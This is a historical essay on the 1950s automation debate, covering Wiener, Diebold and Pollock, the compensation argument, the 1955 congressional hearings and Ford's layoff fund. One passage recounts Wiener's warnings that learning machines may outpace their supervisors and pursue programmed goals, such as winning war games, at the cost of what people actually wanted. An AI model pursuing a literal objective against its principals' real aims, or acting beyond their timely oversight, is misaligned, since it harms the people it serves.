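# Friedrich Pollock, Norbert Wiener, Hannah Arendt and the automation debate of the 1950s

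## Wiener's warning and Diebold's optimism, 1948 to 1954

Friedrich Pollock (1894–1970) was a German economist and a founder of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, home of the Frankfurt School of social theory. In 1956 he published one of the first book-length studies of automation and its likely effects on jobs, factories and society. Americans had begun the debate, and his book is easiest to judge alongside the views of its other participants: the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the management consultant John Diebold, the philosopher Hannah Arendt, and the unions, employers and politicians of the United States and West Germany.

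Automation, broadly, is production in which machines also do the steering and checking that workers used to do. A favourite example in the 1950s was the machining of engine blocks at the plant Ford opened in Cleveland, Ohio, early in the decade. A block starts as a rough casting, and machine tools mill its faces flat, bore the cylinders and drill dozens of holes. In an older plant, workers moved the block from one machine to the next, clamped it in place, started the cut and took it off. At Cleveland, automatic equipment did the moving and clamping. Each block advanced one station, the tools along the line cut together and drew back, and every block advanced again.

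According to a comparison that circulated widely at the time, machining 154 engine blocks an hour took 41 workers, against 117 by older methods. This was a cut of about 65 per cent on one line in one plant. The comparison does not show whether the other 76 workers suffered technological unemployment, meaning loss of work caused by labour-saving technique and not by a fall in demand. That depends on whether Ford or anyone else had other jobs for them.

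### Transfer lines and thermostats

Much of the later debate centred on feedback, in which a machine measures its own output and uses the error to correct its next action. A household thermostat works this way. If it is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 17, it switches the boiler on, and when the room reaches 20 degrees it switches the boiler off. If somebody opens a window and the temperature falls, the boiler starts again. The thermostat does not need to detect the open window, because it responds only to the difference between the setting and the measured temperature.

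In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) traced the idea back at least to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, whose spinning weights fly outward as the engine speeds up and move a lever that reduces the flow of steam.

A transfer line can run without a feedback loop. It repeats a fixed sequence of movements, and if a drill wears down, it will keep making bad holes until a gauge or a worker stops it. Wiener noted that the ordinary screw machine likewise made screws in quantity with hardly any human help and no special use of feedback. In an oil refinery, by contrast, instruments measure the process continuously and controllers adjust it in response. Contemporaries called the linking of machine tools by automatic transfer equipment "Detroit automation". It needed little or no computing, so the famous Cleveland figures came from a kind of plant that drew rather little on the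 new science of control.

Delmar S. Harder, a Ford vice-president, coined the word "automation" with transfer devices in mind. Accounts date this between 1946 and 1948; Bassett and Roberts (2019), in *Automation Now and Then*, give 1947. They report that by 1956 a British government department listed three competing meanings: transfer devices, automatic control of a whole production process, and information processing by digital computer. Pollock used the word broadly, for machines that direct and check production as well as carry it out. James Bright, who made perhaps the most careful attempt at a definition, gave up in 1958 and instead ranked production technology on 17 levels, starting with bare hands. Because the word had no settled meaning, people who disagreed about how many jobs automation would destroy were often talking about different machines.

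### Wiener's argument about routine judgement

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could aim ahead of it. This work convinced him that engineers could treat messages between machines much as they treated messages between people. He gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* became a surprise best-seller.

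Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage of Wiener's 1948 book that set off the argument over jobs. Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm. An American pick-and-shovel labourer could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new revolution was bound to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". The phrase "second industrial revolution" refers to this replacement of routine human judgement by machines.

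Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener explained to general readers why he thought the automatic factory was technically close. Vacuum tubes could amplify a tiny electrical signal enough to control a machine as heavy as a steel-rolling mill. Engineers could therefore put the discriminating part of a machine in a small, cheap, separate unit, where power hardly mattered. A computing machine would be at the centre of his automatic factory. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and thickness gauges would supply it with readings, and motors and valves would carry out its instructions. The instruments would then report the results back to it, completing a feedback loop.

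Wiener also addressed the obvious objection, which was cost. The big research computers of the day cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but nearly every one was a new design. He estimated that the price would fall to tens of thousands if a settled model were built in tens or twenties, and that a smaller machine, adequate for running a factory, might cost a few thousand. Different factories could use the same model because the instructions were on a tape. Preparing the tape was skilled work, but a specialist largely had to do it only once.

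Wiener saw no special protection for white-collar workers, since data for cost accounting could pass straight from the production line into the computer, and much routine correspondence could go onto punched cards. But he could not see such machinery in the corner grocery or the corner garage, where the business was too small or the work too varied, and he thought farm labourers were partly safe because of the ground they had to cover and the weather.

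Wiener wrote that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone competing with slaves has to accept a slave's terms. In other words, an employer will pay a person no more than it costs to run a machine that does the same task, and that may be less than a person can live on. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He thought industrialists would install the new tools wherever they expected a quick profit, whatever the later damage. The slump might ruin even the industries that had automated, but an individual owner could take his money and leave before the crash.

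The argument about a single task is sound, but it implies mass unemployment only if no one else will hire the displaced workers. Wiener supported this premise mostly with his remark about people of average attainments, which he asserted but did not demonstrate, and he admitted that the economics of timing lay outside his expertise. In *The Economics of Cybernation*, Mattick (1962) challenged the premise from the left. He observed that machines had displaced workers throughout the history of capitalism while the work force kept growing. If displaced Americans could not find new jobs, the cause might be slow investment rather than the machines.

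Wiener predicted that, without a major war or political upheaval, the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own. He expected a war with Russia to drain the factories of men and bring about the automatic age in under five years. A newspaper report of August 1950, reposted by the website Afflictor, carries the same estimate and a warning of a "decade or more of ruin and despair". The revised edition of 1954 still gives ten to twenty years, which puts the predicted dates four years later.

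Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, remarked that the predicted decade of ruin appeared to have been postponed by at least 17 years. Wiener did not concede, and in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc*, he treated unemployment from automatic machinery as no longer conjecture.

### Managers and unions

The two editions of *The Human Use of Human Beings* differ most in Wiener's attitude to the people who would introduce automation. Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reissue, quotes the book's original statement of purpose, which was to explain what the machines could do and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of them. In the 1950 edition, Wiener grouped "Strong Men in Business" with Fascists as admirers of organisations in which orders come down and nothing goes back up. In its closing pages he accused America's "great merchant princes" of admiring Russian propaganda methods. Most of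 this was gone from the 1954 edition. Heims regrets the loss of bluntness and suggests that in the McCarthy years a publisher would naturally have preferred a less political book.

Businessmen had also started inviting Wiener to speak. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he warned that automatic factories might come too quickly. In the 1954 edition he wrote that he had taken part in two large meetings with representatives of management since the book first appeared, and was delighted to find many of them aware of the social dangers. He no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950.

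Judging by the same chapter, Wiener did not come to trust industrialists very far. A page before the hopeful passage, he still says that they have "very few inhibitions" about taking all the profit out of an industry and leaving the public to pick up the pieces. He had met some well-meaning managers, but he had not revised his account of what competition and quick profits would push them to do, and on that account good will at a conference would make little difference.

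Wiener had tried the unions first, writing on 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. *Progress without People* (Noble, 1995) prints the letter in full. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should go into making automatic control mechanisms, and he had turned it down. He would have advised it to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments at one end and moving shafts at the other, and feed the position of the shafts back into the computer. The result would be "the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line. He thought the unemployment this caused under "the present industrial set-up" could only be disastrous. He expected it within ten to twenty years in any event, and in wartime within perhaps two, a shorter period than the one in his book.

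Wiener told Reuther that refusing was not enough, because somebody else would soon give the same advice. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organisation dedicated to labour. Or, if Reuther thought the ideas should be suppressed, Wiener would support him. The second offer is hard to reconcile with Wiener's own warning that the ideas were "very much in the air", since a union cannot suppress ideas that any competent engineer might soon have. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for an honest and liberal industrial group, but he admitted he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the results.

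Reuther, who would testify to Congress about automation in 1955, telegraphed four days later that he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk once the union had finished its negotiations with Ford. He asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit.

### Machines that take instructions literally

Apart from the effect on wages, Wiener worried about what people would ask machines to do. In a 1949 essay, "The Machine Age", quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He thought that people who gain the power to have their wishes granted are more likely to use it stupidly than wisely.

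In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discussed a suggestion by Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had gone further in a review of *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde*, imagining a *machine à gouverner* that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best policy. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that some group of people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them.

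By the end of the decade Wiener was less sure that crudeness offered protection. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that could learn. The simplest checkers programs score each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then play the move with the highest score. The learning program stopped from time to time to review past games and changed the weights to those that best fit the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

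A programmer who can be beaten this way no longer fully understands what the machine is doing. He might work it out eventually, but the machine acts faster than he can study it, and an explanation is useless once the damage is done. Wiener described a person supervising a machine as part of a feedback loop, needing timely information as much as the power to act. He compared a supervisor without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

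Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By doing exactly what its program specified, the factory could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example, a machine trained for nuclear war, was worse. Nobody could train it on real experience, so the training would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

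### Diebold's automatic factory

According to an essay in the magazine The American Interest, John Diebold came to automation through the same anti-aircraft guns. He became curious about their radar-controlled fire while serving in the merchant marine during the war, and later went to Harvard Business School to pursue the interest. He and a team there wrote a report, "Making the Automatic Factory a Reality", which came out just before his own book, *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952), as McCarty (2022) notes in *Diebold and the automatic factory*. Müggenburg and Pias (2014), in *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?*, credit Diebold's book with opening the automation debate. It appeared in German as *Die automatische Fabrik* in 1955, a year before Pollock's study, and Arendt drew on it in 1958.

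Diebold wrote for managers, and he thought their way of thinking was the main obstacle to automation. They looked at a factory as it stood and asked which worker a machine could replace. In his view, a firm had to redesign the process, the machinery and sometimes the product, not just attach new controls to an old process. For example, it is hard to build a machine that imitates a worker soldering the wires in a radio. In 1947 the British engineer John Sargrove avoided this problem by changing the radio's design. His equipment sprayed metal into grooves in a moulded plate to form the wiring.

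Diebold saw Detroit automation as an extension of the old approach. Bassett and Roberts recount that he told a congressional committee in 1955 that transfer devices were mere mechanisation and that the oil refinery was a true example of automation. He conceded that automatic control had a long history, citing a continuous-process flour mill of 1784. He thought the new idea was to treat production as a single system that gathers and uses information about itself, and to extend that approach to the office.

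This also meant that change would be gradual and would not reach everywhere, since redesign takes time and money and each firm has to do it for its own products. Diebold rejected the idea that computers would soon spread to every sector, and according to The American Interest he regularly complained that critics argued from anecdotes in the absence of hard facts. He did not deny that automation could increase unemployment, but he expected education and training to reduce the harm.

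Diebold promised that automation would improve work for those who stayed in the factory. Assembly-line workers have to keep up with the conveyor, and automation, he wrote, "provides the answer to the human problem of machine pacing". In *Automation*, the British Marxist Michael Kidron (1956) disputed this. He agreed that a fully automatic plant would free workers from the machine's rhythm, but argued that a partly automatic one did the reverse, because anyone left between two automatic machines had to load and unload at the speed of the whole line.

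Kidron's strongest testimony came from Stanley Tylak, a 61-year-old job setter with 27 years at Ford, whom the company had moved from its River Rouge foundry machine shop to an automated engine plant. Tylak told the *New York Post* that he worked on a machine with about 80 drills and 90 lights and switches, which he had to watch constantly because one fault stopped the entire line. He could not keep up and took a lower-paid job. Diebold could have replied that a transfer line was not automation as he defined it. That would have defended his definition but not helped Tylak, and car workers in the mid-1950s were mostly encountering transfer lines.

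### Where the two men disagreed

Diebold took a good deal from Wiener, including the phrase "second industrial revolution", and some of their disagreement was only a difference in tone. Wiener expected the change to take ten to twenty years in peacetime, and he exempted small shops and varied work, which partly matches what Diebold said about limited reach. Wiener also agreed that repetitive factory work was "deadly uninteresting" and that its disappearance might be a good thing in the long run.

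Diebold doubted that mass unemployment would follow, whereas Wiener thought it certain if industry went on behaving as it had. This disagreement stemmed from another about engineering. Wiener believed that one general-purpose machine, cheap once produced in quantity, would suit many factories with a change of tape. If so, the technology could spread quickly and firms would have little time to adjust. Diebold believed that each firm would have to rethink what it made and how it made it, which would slow the spread of automation. He also thought Wiener wrong to treat people and machines as equivalent, and complained of automation's reputation as "a mystical pseudoscience of robots and giant brains".

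Over the following years, automation spread at a pace closer to what Diebold expected than to what Wiener did. In mid-1961, eleven years into the ten to twenty that Wiener had predicted, the United States had 5,371 computers at work, and the military owned 40 per cent of them, according to figures that Bassett and Roberts take from the historian Thomas Rid. Employment stayed fairly high through the mid-1950s, but so few of the machines Wiener described were in place that this could not show what would happen to jobs once they arrived.

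## Pollock's study of automation, 1955 to 1957

When Friedrich Pollock took up the American debate about automation, there were few automatic factories to study, despite the many predictions about them. He had spent years in exile in the United States and wrote about automation there for German readers, who had seen little of it.

Pollock came from a family of industrialists and took his doctorate in 1923 with a thesis on Marx's theory of money, according to Jacobin's *Friedrich Pollock Is a Crucial Guide to the Rise of Automation* (2023). He visited the Soviet Union in 1927 and wrote a book on its first decade of economic planning. In a 1941 essay, "State Capitalism", he described economies in which the state, under a dictatorship or a democracy, replaces the market in directing production. He therefore began studying automation believing that a government could direct an industrial economy,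 but might do so for bad ends.

Pollock's essay "Automation in USA" appeared in 1955 in *Sociologica*, a volume for the sixtieth birthday of his friend Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director in exile. His book on automation followed in 1956 in the Institute's sociology series, subtitled "materials for judging the economic and social consequences". It was translated into Italian the same year, French and English in 1957, and Japanese in 1958. The English translation, by W. O. Henderson and W. H. Chaloner, appeared in Britain as *The Economic and Social Consequences of Automation* and in New York as *Automation: A Study of Its Economic and Social Consequences*. The French edition, *L'Automation*, included a preface by the sociologist Georges Friedmann and a study by Pierre Rolle. Pollock published a revised German edition in 1964.

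### What was new about automation

Pollock asked whether automation was a new industrial revolution or just another phase of technical development, which society could leave to engineers and managers. He discussed the possible answers in a Munich lecture, printed in 1956 in the collection *Revolution der Roboter*. Frey (2024), in *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia?*, summarises the three definitions Pollock offered. Automation might be a new name for mechanisation, which began when early humans first used tools. It might mean radically new production methods, such as machines that control other machines. Or it might mean machines that take over tasks only people could do before, chiefly "brain functions", so that direct labour might vanish from factories and offices.

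According to Frey, Pollock thought the new word was justified mainly by the social consequences he expected: mass unemployment and, with it, a threat to social stability.

This is close to circular. If automation means technology that causes mass unemployment, the forecast of mass unemployment is true by definition, and a computer that leaves employment unchanged does not count as automation. Pollock needed a way to recognise automation before its effect on jobs was known. According to Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025), the 1956 book provided one by distinguishing automation from mechanisation by the growing role of information in controlling production. A power drill that a worker has to check and adjust is mechanisation, while one that resets itself from a gauge is automation. An observer can see this difference on the factory floor.

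Diebold had made nearly the same distinction when he described production as a system that gathers and uses information about itself. The idea of a second industrial revolution came from Wiener, and Pollock put the phrase in the subtitle of his 1955 essay. Not everyone on the left saw a break with the past. Kidron, writing in the same year as Pollock's book, defined automation simply as "full mechanization". The definition affects the forecast, because anyone who regards automation as more mechanisation can point to 150 years in which machines displaced workers and employment still grew. That record is a weaker guide if automation differs in kind from earlier mechanisation.

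### The American evidence

Pollock's evidence was largely American and second-hand. The Charnel-House's *On the work of Friedrich Pollock*, a blog post introducing a scan of the English edition, calls the book a workmanlike survey of other people's studies. The book's bibliography runs to 15 pages. Relying on American studies made sense in 1956, since the United States had most of the automated plants and most of the research on them.

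Reports from individual plants, like the Cleveland comparison, did not record what happened to the displaced workers, and national figures offered little support for Pollock's forecast. Unemployment in the United States averaged about 4 per cent in 1956. In West Germany industry was still taking on workers, and its share of employment was 47.6 per cent in 1960, according to Frey, higher than at any earlier date he gives. Pollock was predicting a reversal that had not yet begun in either country, so his forecast depended heavily on economic reasoning.

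### The compensation argument

The standard answer to fears like Pollock's was the compensation argument, the claim that lower prices, new demand and machine-building create as many jobs as labour-saving methods remove.

In a hypothetical example, a factory employs 1,000 people, each of whom makes 100 radios a year, and it sells all 100,000. New equipment then doubles output per worker to 200 radios. The factory cuts its price, and sales rise by half, to 150,000. It now needs 150,000 ÷ 200 = 750 workers, so 250 jobs are lost even though sales have grown. To keep all 1,000 workers, it would have to sell 200,000 radios. In general, employment holds steady only if output grows as fast as output per worker.

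The price cut might have to raise sales a great deal to keep the same number of workers employed. Suppose wages make up 40 per cent of the price of a radio. Doubling output per worker halves the wage cost of each radio, so the factory can cut the price by 20 per cent if the new equipment adds nothing to its other costs. That 20 per cent cut would have to double sales. This can happen with a new product that most households want and cannot quite afford, but it is hard to imagine with bread.

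According to the compensation argument, workers who lose their jobs at the radio factory can find work elsewhere, because its customers have money left over to spend on other things and somebody has to build the new equipment. But building equipment cannot normally replace all the lost jobs. If a machine took as much labour to build and maintain as it saved, and wages were equal, its buyer would save nothing on labour. Much therefore depends on where the savings go, how soon somebody spends them, and whether a fifty-year-old radio assembler can do the jobs this spending creates, perhaps in another town.

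Pollock did not expect the market to manage this by itself. He expected technological unemployment in industry to grow as automation spread, even though he was writing during a long boom, when most people were optimistic. The Charnel-House notes that he never mentions Marx by name but uses the term "relative surplus population", Marx's expression for workers whom capital no longer needs.

His earlier work suggests one reason. According to Rolf Wiggershaus's history of the Frankfurt School, as excerpted by The Charnel-House, Pollock thought in the 1920s that capitalism's weakness lay in disproportions between the sectors of the economy, and he put less weight on the falling rate of profit, which his colleague Henryk Grossmann emphasised. If he was right, the danger with automation is that nobody coordinates the firms shedding workers with those that might hire them. Factories can install machines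 in a year or two, while new industries may take a decade to grow.

This is a good argument that compensation can fail, but not that it will. Frey describes a later case, taken from the economist David Autor, in which it succeeded. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work, which made each branch cheaper to run, so American banks opened more branches, and tellers spent more of their time selling the bank's services. Compensation worked here because demand for branches happened to be elastic enough. Pollock had no general reason to think that demand would always fall short, nor did his opponents have one to think it would always be sufficient.

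### A technical elite

Pollock also forecast that automation would divide a small technical elite from everyone else. Even if every displaced worker found another job, the people who designed, programmed and maintained automatic plants would understand how production worked, and most others would not. A machinist's or bookkeeper's skills would lose their value if a machine could make the judgments as well as do the cutting or adding.

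Wiener had also expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive automation, but he was thinking mainly of wages. Pollock saw a political danger as well, because the people with the most expertise can come to hold the most power. If a few specialists make the decisions that everyone's livelihood depends on, other people can hardly judge those decisions, let alone contest them.

Pollock's remedy was planning. He complained of "facile optimists" who praised the blessings of automation and ignored the economic changes needed to obtain them. But he also wrote, in the 1957 translation, that automation could "help to banish poverty relatively quickly from the face of the earth" if society used it deliberately for human welfare. In the 1964 edition he suggested that it might become the "pacemaker" of a rational social order. Frey takes him to mean that dealing seriously with automation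 would require people to consider an economy beyond capitalism.

This remedy is hard to reconcile with Pollock's fear of a technical elite, since planners are themselves a technical elite. He had met the problem before in his Soviet study, where he recorded that 13 of the 24 leading members of the central office of Gosplan, the state planning commission, were engineers. Wiggershaus complains that Pollock's only response was that specialists and theoreticians would have to legitimise the engineers' work. He adds that Pollock left politics aside in that book and mostly compared the plan with the market, so his evidence that planning was feasible might have supported a fascist planned economy equally well. By 1941 Pollock was distinguishing democratic from dictatorial state control, which partly answers the objection. But an elected government would still depend on experts to tell it what an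 automated economy could produce, and voters would need some means of checking those experts. Kidron argued that the working class should take control of automation through its own independent action. This addresses the question of power more directly, but leaves open how workers would acquire the technical knowledge.

Diebold wanted training to prepare people for the jobs automation would create. Pollock, as Frey reports from the 1964 edition, wanted schooling to help people develop their own interests and organise their free time. Pollock's aim makes sense if automation reduces the total amount of work. If it only changes the kind of work, Diebold's retraining is more urgent.

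Pollock differed from Wiener mainly over the economy. Wiener put much of his effort into warning managers and union leaders. By Pollock's analysis, such warnings can achieve less, because a well-meaning manager whose competitors automate still has to match their costs and cannot create jobs in other industries for the workers he lets go.

### Objections, and a reply on Pollock's behalf

The book reached academic economists quickly. Edgar Salin, a professor at Basel, published a three-page review of the German edition in *Weltwirtschaftliches Archiv*, the journal of the Kiel institute for the world economy (Salin, 1958).

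The most damaging evidence against Pollock's forecast was the employment figures of the next decade. In the mid-1960s a writer in The New York Review of Books conceded that many jobs had disappeared in industries such as printing and coal mining, but questioned whether automation posed "new and wholly unprecedented problems for the economy". The writer was criticising the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, an American group that blamed high unemployment on a radical break in technology. Unemployment had just fallen below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957. Unemployment can also be very high without automation. Mattick recalled that sixteen million Americans had been out of work during the Great Depression.

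Commentary's *Automation and the State* cites an estimate by the Bureau of Labor Statistics that technical advance eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 1953 and 1959. Optimists answered that employment outside farming grew by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963. Pollock's best reply would have been to ask where the new jobs came from. According to a table in the government's manpower report, 46 per cent of this growth came from direct employment by federal, state and local government and another 19 per cent from government procurement, together about 2.8 million jobs. Non-profit institutions supplied 16 per cent and part-time jobs from private demand 14 per cent, which leaves only 5 per cent for everything else.

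On these figures, compensation happened, but private markets accounted for rather little of it. That supports Pollock's view that employment in an automating economy depends on public decisions. It is weaker evidence for the kind of planning he had in mind, since American governments were hiring teachers and buying missiles mostly for reasons unrelated to automation. The table also cannot show how many people private firms would have hired if governments had taxed and spent less.

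### Recent uses of the book

For a long time Pollock's study had few readers, although the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel cited it repeatedly in *Late Capitalism*. Debate about artificial intelligence has renewed some interest in it. In *Mythos der Maschine?* (2024), an issue of the German critical social science journal PROKLA, Peter Schulz starts from Pollock's *Automation* to discuss AI as the automation of knowledge work. This is a natural extension, because Pollock's "brain functions" already included office work.

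Frey makes the fullest use of Pollock, adopting his emphasis on the replacement of human labour and its effects on society. He admits that this leaves some awkward cases. For example, a self-service checkout saves the shop a wage, but the customer now does the work unpaid. Frey's main criticism of the German debate between 2007 and 2016 is that employers, unions and government treated automation largely as a way to compete in world markets. Like Pollock, he thinks automation's consequences depend on how society organises the economy, and he proposes support for wages, public investment and shorter working hours.

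Frey's historical figures suggest that shorter hours have mattered a great deal. Germany's employment rate was almost the same in 1925 and 2000, yet annual working hours per head of population fell from about 1,200 to under 700. In the radio factory, the 750 remaining jobs at 40 hours a week come to 30,000 hours, enough to employ 1,000 people for 30 hours each. If everyone kept the same weekly pay, the wage cost of a radio would fall by a third instead of a half. The factory could not cut its price as far, so it might sell fewer radios and have less work to share.

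Pasquinelli is further from Pollock than his citations might suggest. In *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen* (2024), he called Pollock's book a pioneering treatment of information technology in assembly-line work. But in his 2025 lecture he treats mechanisation and automation as essentially the same thing, whereas Pollock's forecast relied on the distinction between them. He also argues that a theory of automation should explain why machines take the form they do, not just study their "impact" on society. His explanation, which he traces to Adam Smith and Charles Babbage, is that managers first divide work into simple, measurable tasks and engineers then build machines on the same pattern. On this view, Pollock studied the consequences of automation without first explaining the machines. But explaining a machine's design does not show whether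 the workers it displaces will find other jobs.

That question is open again. In their introduction to the PROKLA issue, Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024) judged that AI had so far rarely revolutionised work. They quoted the historian Aaron Benanav's remark that cheaper programming might reduce demand for programmers or allow a backlog of projects to go ahead. The second possibility is the compensation argument applied to software. Benanav blames weak labour markets less on technology than on economic stagnation, which he traces to industrial overcapacity and too little investment.

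## Unions, employers and legislators in the United States and West Germany, 1955 to 1958

Unions, employers and politicians had to respond to automation before anyone knew whether displaced workers would find other jobs. In April 1955 the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the American federation of mass-production unions, held a national conference on automation in Washington. The CIO's president was Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written in 1949. In *Labor Leaders on Automation*, a hostile review for a Trotskyist journal, Chester (1956) judged that the conference was mainly intended to make Congress investigate automation. Congress did so six months after the conference.

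### The hearings of October 1955

A subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report, under Representative Wright Patman of Texas, held nine days of hearings. Its witnesses included the president of General Electric, a vice-president of Ford, Reuther and five other union officials, and Diebold, but not Wiener.

According to Time, Reuther cited the familiar engine-block comparison and predicted that electronic controls would one day run entire plants and offices. Unless the government began to plan, he said, the country would drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression". Gabriel Kolko's *The CIO Faces Automation*, published in the magazine Dissent that September, reported that the CIO wanted public works, better social security, a higher minimum wage and more progressive taxes. The CIO reasoned that if output grew faster than workers' purchasing power, firms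 would be left with unsold goods and lay people off. Kolko thought these demands the most relevant part of the CIO's programme, but complained that the federation gave them the least attention and never explained how it would get them enacted.

Employers pointed to the employment record. The day after Reuther testified, Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, told a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania that fears of automation were "just plain silly". Telephone companies had installed dial phones, yet the number of operators rose by 79 per cent between 1940 and 1950. Manufacturing employment had grown by 73 per cent in 15 years. But around 1940 roughly one American worker in seven was still unemployed, so some of this growth was recovery from the Depression. The telephone figures also stopped at 1950, and Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers reported that mechanisation had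 eliminated some 17,000 operating jobs in 1954 alone.

The industry figures in Kolko's article partly support both sides. Oil refineries raised output by 22 per cent between 1948 and April 1954 while cutting production workers from 147,000 to 137,000. In electronics, the compensation argument held while the market was expanding rapidly. Output rose by 275 per cent between 1947 and 1953, and employment by 40 per cent. Output per worker therefore rose to about 2.7 times its 1947 level (3.75 ÷ 1.4), but firms still hired because sales grew even faster. At the end of 1954, however, the industry was producing about as much as at its 1953 peak with 9 per cent fewer workers.

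At the hearings, most industrial witnesses expected consumers to want so many new products that the working week would hardly shorten, and some predicted a labour shortage. Union witnesses expected hours to fall markedly. Nobody opposed automation itself. Chester noted that the National Association of Manufacturers wanted no government interference in how business used automation.

The subcommittee largely took the employers' side on legislation. Its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 25 November 1955), concluded that "no specific broad-gage economic legislation appears to be called for", because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to high employment. The subcommittee recommended more technical education, a better public employment service and help for areas with persistent unemployment. It also wanted firms to count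 retraining and displacement as costs of automation, to be set against the savings.

Patman and his colleagues doubted that machine-building would create many new jobs, since they expected the newest industries to be highly automated too. They expected more from services, citing the repairmen whose work depended on the mass production of television sets. They also acknowledged that automation was arriving in a boom, and that a recession might "greatly magnify the adjustment pains". Their case against new legislation was therefore strongest while unemployment was low, and unemployment stayed low for less than two years.

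### Supplementary unemployment benefits

By the time of the hearings, Reuther had already won employer-funded layoff benefits. In June 1955 Ford agreed to pay five cents into a trust fund for every hour an employee worked. From June 1956, qualifying workers could draw on the fund if the company laid them off. The fund topped up state unemployment benefit so that a worker received 65 per cent of normal take-home pay for four weeks and 60 per cent for up to 22 more. It would contribute no more than $25 a week per worker.

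This was much less than the "guaranteed annual wage" the union had first proposed. Kolko's article dealt with that proposal. State and company payments together would have given workers with two years' seniority a full 40-hour wage for a year. The company would have paid up to 8 per cent of its current payroll and built up a reserve over five years. Kolko objected that a levy on payrolls brings in less money just when more people need it. The state funds on which the plan relied were also small, with $8.6 billion in reserve nationally in March 1954. In early 1954 a fifth of claimants had used up their 26 weeks of benefit.

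His objection applies even more to the smaller Ford fund. Suppose a plant employs 1,000 people for 2,000 hours a year. At five cents an hour, Ford pays $100,000 a year into the fund. If it lays off 100 people and each draws $25 a week for 26 weeks, they cost the fund $65,000, less than Ford pays in. If Ford lays off 300, they cost $195,000, and the 700 who remain bring in only $70,000 a year. A reserve from good years would delay the shortfall, but workers who lost their jobs permanently would still stop receiving benefits after six months.

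At the April conference, Reuther claimed only that the guarantee would support a worker and his family while he retrained and moved to another job. It was a reasonable way to pay for that support, but a poor answer to the depression he described to Congress. Dealing with a depression required government action, which is why the CIO's demands for public works and tax reform mattered so much.

Kolko also noticed that the scheme favoured people who already had jobs. It gave nothing to school-leavers or workers moving from declining industries, and it might encourage a company to buy machines instead of hiring people who could later claim payments. That incentive was weak in the Ford agreement, since five cents an hour added little to a car worker's wage, but the exclusion of outsiders was more serious. One CIO staff member privately admitted that the guarantee might turn out to be "a glorified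 severance pay scheme".

He was no more hopeful about shorter hours, which create openings for the unemployed only if people who already have jobs do not take them. Rubber workers in Akron, Ohio, had worked six-hour shifts for nearly two decades, and a third of them held two jobs, many in the rubber plants themselves.

### Why the debate reached West Germany

West German unemployment fell from about 11 per cent in 1950 to under 6 per cent in 1955, so job losses did not start the debate there. *Zauberschlüssel zu einem Zukunftsparadies der Menschheit* (Schwarz 2015), a comparison of the automation debates in the two German states, suggests other causes. People remembered the mass unemployment between the wars, and politicians and unions followed American events closely. Automation had also barely begun, which left plenty of room for exaggerated hopes and fears.

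The Social Democratic Party (SPD), then in opposition, also wanted to appear modern and move away from the language of class struggle, but its strong union wing worried about jobs. The idea of a "second industrial revolution" allowed the party to welcome technology and still argue that the state had to control the consequences.

At the Social Democrats' Munich congress in July 1956, the main speakers on automation were Leo Brandt and Carlo Schmid, who had helped write the West German constitution. Schmid wanted the state to use the new computers to forecast the economy's needs, guide young people towards suitable occupations, build training and research centres and prepare useful public works. He distinguished this from a command economy and argued that either the cartels or a democratic state would do the planning. He also demanded an end to the privileged classes' near-monopoly on higher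 education.

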